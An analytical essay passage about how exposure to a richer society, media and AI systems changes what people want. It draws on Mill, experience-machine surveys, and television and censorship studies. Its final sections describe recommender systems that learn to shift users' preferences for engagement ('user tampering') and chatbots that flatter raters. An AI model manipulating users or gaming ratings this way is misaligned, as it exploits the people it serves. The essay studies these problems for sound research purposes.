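| Human life | Other life | Moved to the other side | Moved to the human side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | prefers other life, 65 to 60 | prefers human life, 70 to 55 |
| 60 | 80 | prefers other life, 90 to 60 | prefers other life, 80 to 70 |
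| 60 | 45 | prefers human life, 60 to 55 | prefers human life, 70 to 45 |

In the top row, everyone prefers the life they moved to. Both groups have lived both lives, but their testimony shows only that the gap between the lives is smaller than the bonus. In the other two rows, the gap is large enough that both groups prefer the better life.

Suppose that the top row is correct and that 1,000 people have moved, 990 of them out of the human society and 10 into it. A survey would find that 99% of those who know both lives prefer life across the border. This would satisfy Mill's "all or almost all", even though human life is slightly better for every person surveyed, because the 99% would reflect how many people moved in each direction. Looking at the two groups separately would reveal the mistake, but if nobody born across the border ever tries living in a human town, the survey cannot distinguish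 the top row from the middle one.

The survey would also have to include people who left and came back, because polling only those who still live across the border would miss the emigrants who disliked life there most.

The bonus may not be an error. A person who has lived somewhere for years has friends there and knows how to do things. If the 10 points reflect those goods, each group is right about its own members, but neither can judge for a resident who has not yet made friends or learned how to do things on the other side.

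### Judges who cannot go back

Someone who has lived both with and without heroin may decidedly prefer living with it, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that her life with the drug is better. We might appeal instead to former addicts, who also know both lives and may prefer living without it. But Campbell thinks an addict forced to quit might be better off, for reasons of dignity or autonomy, even if he never comes to appreciate it. If Campbell is right, former addicts can also be wrong about which life is better.

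In the *Odyssey*, some of Odysseus's men eat the lotus and no longer want to go home, so he drags them, weeping, back to the ships. They have known both home and the lotus, but the lotus has made them stop caring about home, and they can no longer think of it as worth having. Their preference is good evidence that eating the lotus is pleasant, but hardly any evidence of how good life in Ithaca is.

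Mill's answer to cases like these was to require that judges be equally capable of enjoying both ways of living. He knew that people often give up higher pleasures for lower ones, but he called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that dies easily from neglect. He thought that by the time such people devote themselves to the lower pleasures, they can no longer enjoy the higher.

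The requirement is sensible but easy to abuse. Defenders of either way of life could dismiss anyone who chose the other by saying she had lost the capacity for theirs. To prevent this, we need evidence of the lost capacity other than her choice. Suppose an emigrant who used to sing in a village choir now finds all human music unbearably simple. If she can no longer hear what moved her in it, she is a poor judge of the choir, though she may once have been an excellent one. If she still enjoys singing her part but would rather be elsewhere, her preference is much stronger evidence.

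Sometimes the loss could be a kind of learning. A person who sees through a swindler cannot go back to enjoying his company, and we do not trust her judgement of him any less for that. So the choir singer might reply that she now hears what was always wrong with the music. To support this, she would have to point to something that other people could also come to hear, including some who still love the choir.

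### Inside the experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a harder case, because its users' capacities may be intact. The machine gives them any experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and these feel exactly as they would in reality. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes at length, people enter for life and forget having done so. They would report wonderful lives but could not compare them with real ones, because they would believe their lives were real.

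In the 1974 version of Nozick's experience machine, users come out every two years to choose their next experiences, so they know both lives. If nearly all of them went back in, life in the machine would seem to be better by Mill's test. Nozick objects that people want to do things and to live in contact with reality, as well as to have pleasant experiences. Returning users are experts on how the machine feels, but they can't tell from that how much contact with reality is worth.

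Most people side with Nozick when they hear the story. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students in New Zealand preferred reality. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that such answers reflect a status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 he reversed the story, asking students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been simulated and then to choose between staying in the machine and going back to reality.

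De Brigard put each version of the question to about 24 students. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when he said nothing about their real lives. When reality was a maximum security prison, 13% chose it, and when it meant living as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. In a further version, he added that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

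We can learn little from the prison result, because anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is more surprising, since wealth did not make reality more attractive. But with groups this small, 54% and 50% differ by about one student, and either figure could easily be off by 20 percentage points. De Brigard also did not ask his students Nozick's original question, so any comparison with the usual answer is between different groups of people.

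Weijers tried to remove status quo bias in steps, and the slides for Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, give the effect of each. With Nozick's wording, 16% chose the machine. Cutting irrelevant worries from the story raised that share by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added another 12, and saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine added 12 more. After all three changes, 55% chose the machine. Attachment to the status quo seems to be part of the explanation, but a good deal of the shift came from other changes.

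Basil Smith offered a different explanation in 2011. People who leave the machine lose their friends and familiar places, and it can be rational to want to keep them. When he stressed that returning to reality meant starting life over, 71% of a broader sample chose to stay in the machine.

Weijers later tested how much relationships matter. He asked 140 online workers in the United States whether accepting a permanent place in a machine would be the best thing for them, ignoring the effects on others, and 42% said yes. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in contact with them again. In this group, 68% said yes. Many apparently thought a machine with simulated versions of the people they had lost was better than a reality without them.

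The wording makes a large difference too. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that gives similar pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% with the machine to 53% with the pill, and the pill leaves a person's perception of the world intact, so choosing it does not mean giving up reality in the same way.

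*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) still holds that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain people's reluctance to plug into an experience machine. Some philosophers therefore no longer ask people which life they would enter. Roger Crisp asks us to compare two lives that feel identical, one spent writing a great novel and the other spent in a machine that simulates writing it. Most people seem to think the real one is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that it may be better only morally, because it gives other people a novel to read.

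These experiments don't test Mill's judges directly, because nobody in them had lived both ways. But they give us a reason to discount testimony from both sides of the border. A resident who hates the idea of leaving and an emigrant who would never return may both be attached to whatever life they have. If Smith is right, some of that attachment is reasonable and gives each of them a reason to stay where they are, but it doesn't show which society is better.

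### Chloe as a witness

Chloe went from the human society to the other side and back, and now that she is home, she prefers the other side. This gives her an unusual advantage as a judge, because a bonus for one's present life would push her toward preferring the human society. She resembles someone in the middle row of the earlier table, who prefers the other life even after moving to the human side.

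Her month was short, so novelty may partly explain her preference. She also grew up at home, so her case doesn't show what someone who started in the other way of life would prefer. Asking her again after a year at home would help test the effect of novelty. If her preference fades, it may have come from enjoying the month as a holiday. If it lasts, novelty is a less likely explanation, though her preference may also have lasted because she expected to leave and refused to settle at home.

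We would want to know whether she can still enjoy what she used to enjoy. Her wish to go back is not enough to show that she can't. If she still laughs with her friends and takes pleasure in her work, she is comparing two lives that are open to her. But if she no longer enjoys anything at home, Ana can take her testimony as a warning about what a month across the border can do, but can learn rather little from it about how good life at home is for someone who has not gone.

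She was also free to return, and she did. This distinguishes her from the lotus-eaters, and from an emigrant who can't leave because her body now depends on treatment that only the other side provides. Testimony counts only if the freedom to return is real. Someone who has sold her house, or who would come back to an empty village, may have strong reasons to convince herself that she chose well.

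Chloe is asking to be let in, so she has a reason to praise the civilization if it admits only a few newcomers. Someone who had given up on leaving might have a reason to criticize it. An interviewer could remove one of Chloe's motives by promising that nothing she said would affect her application, but she would still want to have been right.

Within these limits, she can tell Ana much about ordinary days on the other side, such as how people treat a visitor or whether good health feels the way Ana imagines. To learn about the second century, Ana would need someone who has lived it. The most useful witness would be a person born across the border who has since spent some years in a human town, is free to go home, and has nothing to gain from either answer. If he had come to love the town and still thought the other life better, Ana should take him seriously. She would have reason to reconsider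 the emigrants' letters if he wanted to stay in the town.

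## What happened when people saw richer or freer ways of life

Many people have watched, read about or joined a society richer or freer than their own, though nobody has lived next to a superintelligent civilization. Some researchers measured what these people learned, while others measured what they wanted, how satisfied they were or what they did. These can change independently. Ben learned something and asked to leave, whereas Eve came to want more, stayed where she was and liked her life less.

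### An open gate that few people used

The Chinese government blocks many foreign news sites, including those of the BBC and The New York Times, though software that bypasses the blocks is fairly cheap. For an experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing in late 2015. They set aside the 331 who already used such software and randomly chose two-thirds of the others to receive it free for 18 months. They also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news during the first four months.

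Students who received access alone made little use of it. Only 55% activated the software, while 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated theirs. Even among regular users, fewer than 5% often read foreign news. They spent about half their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter.

The encouragement came in two phases. For the first two months, students received newsletters describing which foreign sites existed and how their coverage differed from the domestic press, but reading did not increase. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times. Among those who had activated the software, reading rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. The payments stopped in March 2016, but the students were still reading a year later, and 23% of the encouraged group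 paid to renew when the free subscription ran out. The newsletters' lack of effect suggests that telling people about foreign sites is not enough, although Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look."

By the end, the encouraged students with access differed from the others in most of the ways Chen and Yang measured. Out of seven questions on censored events, they answered about 0.9 more correctly. They expected China's economy to grow by 5.92% in 2017, 0.9 percentage points less than the others expected. On a scale from 0 to 10, their satisfaction with the government was 1.25 points lower for its economic performance and 1.31 points lower for its political performance. While 21.1% of the other students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, the share in the encouraged group was 13.5 percentage points higher. These were only plans, but the students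 reported no more protesting or voting than before, so they seem to have thought more about leaving than about changing things at home.

Some of this looks like Ben's kind of change. A student who expects slower growth in China has a new reason to study elsewhere, even if her values are the same. But the encouraged students also attached more importance to living in a democracy, which may be a change in what they cared about. Chen and Yang say that their experiment cannot show whether the students kept reading because of new beliefs or new preferences, and habit might explain some of it too. Not every belief became more accurate. The encouraged students raised their forecasts of American growth, which moved them further from the true figure, and they expected the Chinese stock market to be slightly lower than it turned out to be.

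The experimenters chose the newspaper and wrote the quizzes, on subjects such as polluted groundwater and labour unrest, so the encouraged students fall somewhere between Ben, who asked, and Dev, whose display someone else selected. The sample was also unusual because most of the students attended an elite university, and 24% dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group. The result for access alone is probably more useful at the border, where many residents may never look across. Keeping a promise to leave them alone could depend on nobody paying them to start looking.

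### Wanting more without being less content

Before reunification, most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district, which people nicknamed the "valley of the clueless". East Germans rarely moved house, and Dresden resembled the other districts in income, housing and much else. Researchers have therefore compared East Germans with and without the signal almost as if access had been random.

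In the winter of 1988–89, East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research surveyed 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults. The economists Hyll and Schneider (2013) used the answers in *Der Einfluss des Fernsehkonsums auf unsere Präferenzen* to study material wants, such as how important it was to people to acquire a house, land or an expensive car. They estimate that watching Western television daily instead of never raised a person's chance of having high consumption aspirations from 9% to 14%. Surveys from the early 1970s, when fewer people watched Western channels, show no regional difference in the incomes people aspired to, so the people of Dresden had probably not always wanted less.

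Hyll and Schneider adopt a theory of happiness in which satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they want. If television raises wants while incomes stay the same, viewers should end up less satisfied, as Eve did. But Hyll and Schneider infer this fall from the theory rather than measuring it.

Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used what appears to be the same survey to study support for the East German regime. They could not simply compare viewers with non-viewers, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Instead they compared districts, and in its simplest form their estimate is:

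effect of watching = (average support where the signal reached − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching where the signal reached − share watching in Dresden)

Western television surprisingly made young East Germans more attached to their country and more inclined to accept its official ideology. Where the signal reached, about 98% of respondents watched at least occasionally, compared with about 32% in Dresden. Attachment to East Germany was about 0.14 points higher on a four-point scale in the districts with the signal. Dividing that gap by the difference in viewing, roughly 0.66, gives an estimated effect of 0.22 points.

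Kern and Hainmueller think the explanation is entertainment. Western television raised viewers' satisfaction with their leisure options by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have put some of them off the West by showing unemployment and crime, but the evidence for this is weaker. Regional figures on applications to emigrate fit the survey results. Respondents had reason to be careful about what they told a state institute, even though they put unmarked questionnaires into a sealed urn. Their caution would distort the comparison only if people in Dresden were more or less candid than people elsewhere.

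If both analyses are right, Western television made young East Germans want more possessions but also made them more content with their evenings and with the East German state. Someone can want a better car and still enjoy what is on television tonight. So if Eve wants more after seeing life across the border, we can't conclude from that alone that she is less satisfied or closer to leaving. If she could enjoy the other side's films and music at home, she might be happier there than if she had never heard of them.

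Reunification in 1990 then made Western goods available to everyone. Bursztyn and Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, examined household spending afterwards and found no sign that former viewers spent more in total or saved less than people from areas without the signal. But former viewers did spend 1.5% more on a category of goods for each extra minute per day that West German television had advertised it in the 1980s. This difference had disappeared by 1998.

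That seems at odds with the finding on aspirations, since people who want more might be expected to buy more. But income limits spending, and everyone in the east could watch Western channels by 1990, so people from Dresden may have come to want as much. The advertising effect looks more like a change in preferences about means than in core preferences, because former viewers already knew which products they wanted to try first, and everyone else learned this over a few years of shopping.

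### What was on the screen

Brazil's military government backed one television network, Rede Globo, to unify the country. The government had no policy of reducing births. But in the network's hugely popular soap operas, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had one, when real Brazilian families were much larger.

Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) could compare births before and after it arrived. Women within its reach were 0.6 percentage points, or 6%, less likely to give birth in a given year, about what two more years of schooling would predict. The effect was largest among poorer and less educated women. It was absent below the age of 25 and reached 11% between 35 and 44, so women seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later.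 Fertility in Brazil fell by about a third between 1980 and 1991, so television can account for only a small part of the decline.

La Ferrara and colleagues suspect that the stories mattered more than television itself. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name babies after that year's soap opera characters. A rival network that showed imported Mexican and American programmes had no detectable effect on births, perhaps because viewers did not see their own lives in those programmes. Still, the two networks differed in other ways. Some women may have learned from the screen that a small family was possible, and others may have come to value one. The census recorded births but not attitudes, so it cannot distinguish these two groups, just as it could not distinguish Ben from Ana.

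This bears on how closely a display must resemble its viewers' lives. A resident might feel nothing while watching superintelligent minds at work, yet be badly unsettled by seeing a former neighbour thrive among them.

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) studied attitudes as well as behaviour in India. It used a yearly survey of the same rural households from 2001 to 2003, a period when cable television reached 21 of the survey's 180 villages. After cable arrived, women reported more autonomy, less acceptance of wife-beating and less preference for sons. Some of these changes were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education.

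Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran Jensen and Oster's analysis and mostly reproduced the results, but found that cable had no effect on women without any education, who made up more than half the sample. In Brazil, less educated women had responded most. The result on wife-beating also depended heavily on one of six questions, which Jensen and Oster had described wrongly. Without that question, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, the effect disappeared. They also warn that a study this small is liable to produce false positives.

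If cable television did change some women's minds about wife-beating, few people would want to restore the women's earlier view for the sake of authenticity. On Enoch's account, that view was already less their own because injustice had shaped it.

Television reached Fiji's Nadroga province in 1995. Ethnic Fijians had traditionally admired large bodies and good appetites, and doctors had recorded only one case of anorexia in the country. The anthropologist and psychiatrist Anne Becker and her colleagues surveyed 63 schoolgirls within weeks of television's arrival and another 65 at the same two schools three years later. The share who scored high on a questionnaire about disordered eating rose from 12.7% to 29.2%. None of the girls in the first group reported vomiting to control their weight, but 11.3% of the second did. By 1998, 74% said they felt too big or fat at least some of the time,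 although average weight for height had barely changed.

Becker notes that Fiji was also changing rapidly in those years, both socially and economically, so television may not fully explain the findings. The two samples were small and contained different girls. The psychiatrist Crisp (2002), in *A tale of corruption*, still accepted that the findings support a link with television.

Crisp's title treats the change as a corruption of the girls' wants, and most readers would probably agree, but it is harder to say which theory of authenticity supports them. Some of the girls seem to have approved of their wish to be thinner, and 40% of the 30 interviewed said that losing weight would help them find work or be more useful at home. In the same interviews, 77% said television had influenced how they saw their own bodies, so most of them knew about the cause. A girl who knew this and still wanted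 to be thin might pass Colburn's test of whether a desire survives discovery of its cause. If her new want is defective, the better explanations are that it harms her and that it rests on a false belief about what thinness would bring.

The studies recorded different parts of what exposure can do. Plans and attitudes in the table are people's own reports.

| Study | What people learned or believed | What they wanted | How satisfied they were | What they did |
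|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Yang | censored news, economic forecasts | uncensored access, study abroad | less satisfied with the government | read foreign news, renewed access |
| Hyll and Schneider | – | more possessions | – | – |
| Kern and Hainmueller | – | – | more satisfied with leisure | regional applications to emigrate |
| Bursztyn and Cantoni | – | – | – | spent more on advertised goods |
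| Jensen and Oster | – | fewer preferred sons | – | births, school enrolment |
| La Ferrara and colleagues | – | – | – | had fewer children |
| Becker and colleagues | – | to be thinner | many disliked their bodies | dieting, vomiting |

None of these studies followed the same people's overall life satisfaction from before exposure until long afterwards. That is the evidence we would most need to say how common Eve's experience is.

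### Living on the other side and coming back

In a 1753 letter to Peter Collinson, Benjamin Franklin described people who had lived among both colonists and Native Americans. He wrote that a Native American child raised by colonists would return to his own people for good after a single visit. Colonists whom Native Americans had captured young also tended to go back to the people who had raised them. Their friends ransomed them and treated them kindly, but they soon grew disgusted with English life and the labour needed to support it, and returned to the woods at the first opportunity. Franklin had heard of one man who came home to a good estate, found it too much trouble and gave it to his younger brother.

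The historian James Axtell collected such cases in a 1975 article. In 1764, Colonel Henry Bouquet forced Native communities in Ohio to hand over more than 200 captives. The communities had to tie some of them up to deliver them, and a few of the women later ran back. Axtell explained the captives' attachment largely by adoption. Native families often adopted captives to replace relatives who had died, and treated them as full members of the household. Captives who stayed spoke of affection, equality and freedom from worry.

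The colonists had more tools, books and large buildings, but some people who knew both ways of life did not think these made up for what they would lose. Anyone who ranked the two societies by their manufactured goods would have expected these people to prefer the colonists' way of life. A superintelligent civilization could likewise be richer than human society by every measure we have and still have less of something its visitors turn out to want.

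But captives are poor judges by Mill's standard. They had not chosen to go, many were children when they arrived, and those who died or were killed left no opinion. Alden Vaughan and Daniel Richter later counted captives from New England and concluded that only a small minority had stayed with Native communities, so Franklin's generalisation was far too broad. Some of those who stayed also had little to return to. A raiding party took Mary Jemison from Pennsylvania in the 1750s. When she later had the chance to leave the Seneca, she stayed because, she explained in her memoir, she had Native children and feared that her white relatives would despise them. Her decision is therefore evidence about the welcome she expected as well as about Seneca life.

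Most Amish people in North America stay in their communities, though they can see a richer society every day. The Amish limit their use of technology and baptise people only when they are old enough to choose. At about sixteen, young people enter rumspringa, a period when their parents supervise them less. A few buy cars or move away, but most keep living at home and spend time mainly with other Amish teenagers. Scholars at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that about 85% eventually join the church, with higher rates in the more conservative groups.

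The 85% retention rate does not show that 85% of Amish people prefer their way of life to a modern one. Most Amish children leave school at about fourteen, so those who leave the community have few qualifications, and they stand to lose daily contact with nearly everyone they know. Those deciding today are also descended from people who stayed, which may have made the population unusually suited to Amish life. Researchers often calculate retention from church directories, which tend to miss cases where a whole family left.

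The rules about return probably matter too. A young person who leaves before baptism can usually visit home and change her mind. One who leaves afterwards faces shunning in most groups, though she can come back if she repents. This makes it easier to try the outside world before baptism than after. If a human society at the border adopted similar rules, its retention figures would partly reflect those rules.

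Most East Germans had no realistic chance to leave until 1989. Roughly 340,000 people moved to West Germany that year, out of a population of about 16 million. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern found no evidence that television played an important part in mobilising the protests of that autumn. Young viewers who had felt more attached to East Germany in the winter had an open border by the following November. Their survey answers could not have shown what they would do once they were free to leave.

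### A connection people complained about and kept

The Marubo, an Indigenous people of about 2,000, live in remote villages in the Brazilian Amazon. In 2023 they received satellite internet antennas paid for by an American donor. When a reporter from The New York Times visited the next year, people told him they could now call for help after a snakebite and talk to relatives in distant cities. They also complained about gossip, violent games and teenagers absorbed in their phones. One older woman said that the young had grown lazy and were learning the ways of white people, but asked that nobody take the internet away. Community leaders had already limited the hours when it was on.

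One leader had also worried about young men sharing pornography. Other news outlets turned this into headlines about a tribe addicted to pornography, and The New York Times published a second article to say this was false. Enoque Marubo, who had helped bring the antennas, condemned the claims as prejudiced and disrespectful of his people's autonomy. In 2025 the community sued The New York Times and two other companies for defamation, arguing that the newspaper's original report had portrayed them as unable to cope with the internet. The newspaper defended its reporting.

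We can't tell from a handful of interviews how the Marubo changed on average, but the interviews show how easily outsiders can describe a people's response to something new as liberation or ruin when the people themselves have mixed feelings about it and are busy managing it. For example, someone who recorded only the older woman's complaints would conclude that she wanted her old life back.

### A neighbour unlike any of these

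In all these cases, humans lived on both sides. East Germans could picture themselves with a Western car, and a Brazilian mother knew what a smaller household would be like. Residents have much less experience to draw on when imagining life across the border, so they might respond to it more weakly, as Brazilian viewers may have done with foreign programmes. Or they might respond more strongly, because the appeal of health and long life is easy to understand.

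The influences in these studies were also crude. Nobody wrote Brazilian soap operas to reduce births, and the advertisements East Germans watched were aimed at West Germans. A superintelligent civilization could tailor what it showed each viewer, as it did with Dev, and some AI systems already do this in a limited way. If it tried to persuade people, its effects might be far larger than those measured so far. If it kept its promise not to, the measured effects would be a better guide, though still an uncertain one.

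Differences between two human societies can close, and the effect of West German advertising faded when they did. A civilization that continued to improve might keep offering new things to want, so the effect of comparing ourselves with it might never fade.

Small effects could add up over time. If Amish couples have six children each and 85% of each generation stays, each generation is 2.55 times as large as the last (6 × 0.85 ÷ 2), and the community grows quickly despite its losses. If couples have two children instead, the same retention rate shrinks each generation to 85% of the size of the one before, and after five generations the society is about 44% of its original size (0.85⁵). If the border society has small families, it could lose more than half its people in little over a century even though a large majority of every generation chose to stay.

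## Recommender systems and chatbots that change what people want

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each visitor to a website sees. It continually adjusts its choices to the visitor's reactions, which West German broadcasters could not do for a viewer in Leipzig. If people's tastes respond to what they see, software built to serve their wants also helps to form those wants. An induced preference shift occurs when an AI system's policy changes what its users want.

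### Influence that nobody planned

Most recommenders are myopic, meaning that they show whatever a user is most likely to click on now. Companies have also begun training them to raise engagement over longer periods, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to repeat whatever led to the highest total. When the program acts on people whose tastes can change, it can learn to influence them in five steps:

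1. Engineers choose a number to stand for satisfaction, such as clicks over a month.
2. During training, the program tries many different sequences of recommendations.
3. What a user sees this week affects what she likes next week.
4. Some tastes produce more clicks than others, perhaps because more content suits them or because people who have them choose more predictably.
5. Sequences that happen to move users towards those tastes collect more clicks, so the program learns to use them more often.

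Nobody here sets out to change anyone, and an engineer who read the code would find only an instruction to collect clicks.

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, described an early version of the problem. If a company scores a system on how well it predicts clicks, the system can raise its score by predicting better, but it also has an incentive to alter its present users' tastes or attract more users who are easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden when the system does not act on it, and they warn that a change in training can make the system start doing so.

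The philosopher Nora Ammann worries that the pressure will usually narrow people's values. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, she imagines an AI assistant that gets better at predicting what someone wants to eat by training him to always ask for a burger and fries. A researcher who worked on induced preference shifts replied in a comment that systems need not make people more predictable. For example, clickbait may get a click today but make the user's behaviour harder to predict later. He also distinguished accidental influence, such as a myopic recommender's tendency to make everyone's viewing more alike, from influence that a system learns because it raises the system's score.

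The second kind of influence falls between two of the borderline cases. As with Dev's display, the viewer sees the material because of its effect on her. But no person chose it for that effect, just as nobody arranged for Ana to see her neighbours. If anyone did wrong, it was probably by building or running the system without checking what it would learn.

### Simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a small simulation to see whether a program would discover such a strategy. The program makes 30 recommendations to each simulated reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. Drawing on social media research, they added a rule that articles from the opposing side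 make readers keener on their own side. No reader's chance of clicking on any kind of article can rise above 0.75.

Suppose, for simplicity, that ten right-wing articles raise this reader's chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 0.75. Showing her 30 left-wing articles gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing her ten right-wing articles and then 20 left-wing ones gets 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16. The program loses clicks while the right-wing articles annoy her, but gains more afterwards. With only 18 recommendations, starting with ten right-wing articles would get fewer clicks than showing only left-wing ones, an average of 7 instead of 7.2.

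The trained program found this kind of strategy for every simulated reader except the centrist. With left-wing readers, it tested their leanings, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, and then switched to the left-wing articles they had become keener to read. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result doesn't measure how strong that effect is in real people, but it shows that a program will find and use such an effect if there is one.

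They also propose testing for this behaviour, which they call user tampering, by comparing what the program recommends with what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two differ, the program is exploiting its influence. We could similarly ask whether the civilization that showed Dev the display would have shown him the same thing if it had known that nothing could change what he wanted.

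Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, went further and tried to reduce the influence. Their simulated users behave a little like Elster's fox, drifting towards preferences the recommender seems likely to satisfy while giving some weight to the ones they already have. Users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, so a recommender gets more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. A recommender trained for long-term engagement led nearly all users to the same tastes, while one trained for immediate engagement moved them in the same direction, but less far.

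To decide whether a shift is a problem, Carroll and colleagues compare it with "safe shifts", changes they are willing to trust without claiming they are ideal. One crude baseline is no change at all. Another is how preferences would develop naturally. They would like to define this by imagining someone who can see and digest all available content, but no such person exists, so they use people who receive random recommendations. They then ask how much users would value the same recommended items if those users had the baseline preferences instead of the ones they ended up with.

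| Value of what users chose, judged by | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferences they came to have | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term program scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped create and worst when judged by both baselines. The third program was penalized for moving users away from the baselines, and its engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though it might matter more to a company whose revenue depends on clicks.

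In practice, nobody can look up users' true preferences. Carroll and colleagues trained a second model on records of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it was deployed. With these estimates, the penalised program still did better than the unpenalised one. But the users were simulated, and the experimenters had set them up so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating them. Real people also change their minds for reasons other than what they expect a website to offer them.

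A natural baseline is hard to define at the border too. If the baseline is how residents would have developed with no civilization next door, Ana's change counts as induced, although nobody tried to cause it. The method measures influence, and we would need a further argument to show which influences are interference. Natural changes can also be bad. A resident whose preferences would have narrowed with age might be glad that something prevented it.

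### A reward function that changes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a more general model of an AI system's task. The standard model includes a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a fixed score. In theirs, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. The same event can then have several scores, and someone has to choose which to use.

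In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want to see them all the time if he became a conspiracy theorist. No policy is best by both sets of values, a situation they call normative ambiguity.

An example with two ways of life shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a resident rates each period of life P at 6 and each period of life Q at 2. After a single period of Q, she would rate P at 1 and Q at 9. She can spend the next ten periods in P or in Q.

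| Who does the judging | Ten periods of Q | Ten periods of P |
|---|---|---|
| The self present at each moment | 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| The first self | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| The final self that each life produces | 10 × 9 = 90 | 10 × 6 = 60 |

Q is disastrous by the first self's values but clearly better by the other two standards, and the disagreement is not due to a calculation error.

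The moment-by-moment verdict also depends on how far ahead we look. Q scores 11 to P's 12 over two periods, but 20 to P's 18 over three, because it scores 4 points less than P in the first period and 3 more in each later one. In Bob's case, too, influence becomes worthwhile at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two possible sets of values and a change that cannot be undone. If the best long-run average after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that maximises moment-by-moment satisfaction will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

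The more slowly the resident's values change, the longer it takes before influencing them produces the higher score. If she needed five periods of Q before her values changed, Q would score 5 × 2 + 5 × 9 = 55 over ten periods, and P would score higher. Over twelve periods Q would lead again, by 73 to 72. So a core preference's resistance to change protects it better against a system with a short time horizon than against one with a long time horizon.

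### Eight rules, none of them satisfactory

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what an AI system should maximise when people can change. The table applies them to the resident, assuming that she would go on living P with her present values if the system did nothing.

| Rule | What counts | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, judged by the self living it | Q | Rewards changing people |
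| Final reward | Everything, judged by the last self | Q | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | Everything, judged by the first self | P | Can lock in old values |
| Natural shifts reward | Each moment, judged by the self she would have been without the system | P | No help in improving on natural change |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but her values must develop as they would have without the system | P | May leave little for the system to do |
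| Myopic reward | Only the next step, judged by the present self | P | Can still influence people, and less useful |
| Privileged reward | Everything, judged by one set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the values | Someone has to choose them |
| ParetoUD | No possible self may do worse than under inaction | P | May allow only inaction |

Final reward favours influence even more than real-time reward does. After a single period, Q already scores 9 to P's 6, because the first self's low opinion of that period no longer counts. Chatbots are usually trained in a similar way, since people rate the answers after reading them, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering the reader or hiding something from her.

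An assistant that judges everything by the first self can still have a reason to change her. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he knows it might not make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial values will push him into poetry, and once he is a poet he will hate it. The rule also entrenches whatever values a person had when the system learned them. If our resident had already come to prefer Q when her assistant arrived, it would keep steering her back to Q even if she later tired of it.

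Making a system short-sighted does not solve the problem either. Such a system would leave the resident alone, because P scores 6 and Q scores 2 in the next period. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next period will keep serving it. YouTube explored longer-term planning partly for this reason.

The last rule in the table comes from Carroll and colleagues. It permits influence only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could come to hold. It then rules out any permitted option if another is better by some of those sets of values and worse by none. Ten periods of P are worth 60 to the resident's first self, and each period of Q lowers that total by 4. Any plan that includes Q therefore fails, though her changed self would rate ten periods of Q at 90 and ten of P at only 10. The rule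 prevents the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it would also prevent the system from offering the resident a life she would come to love.

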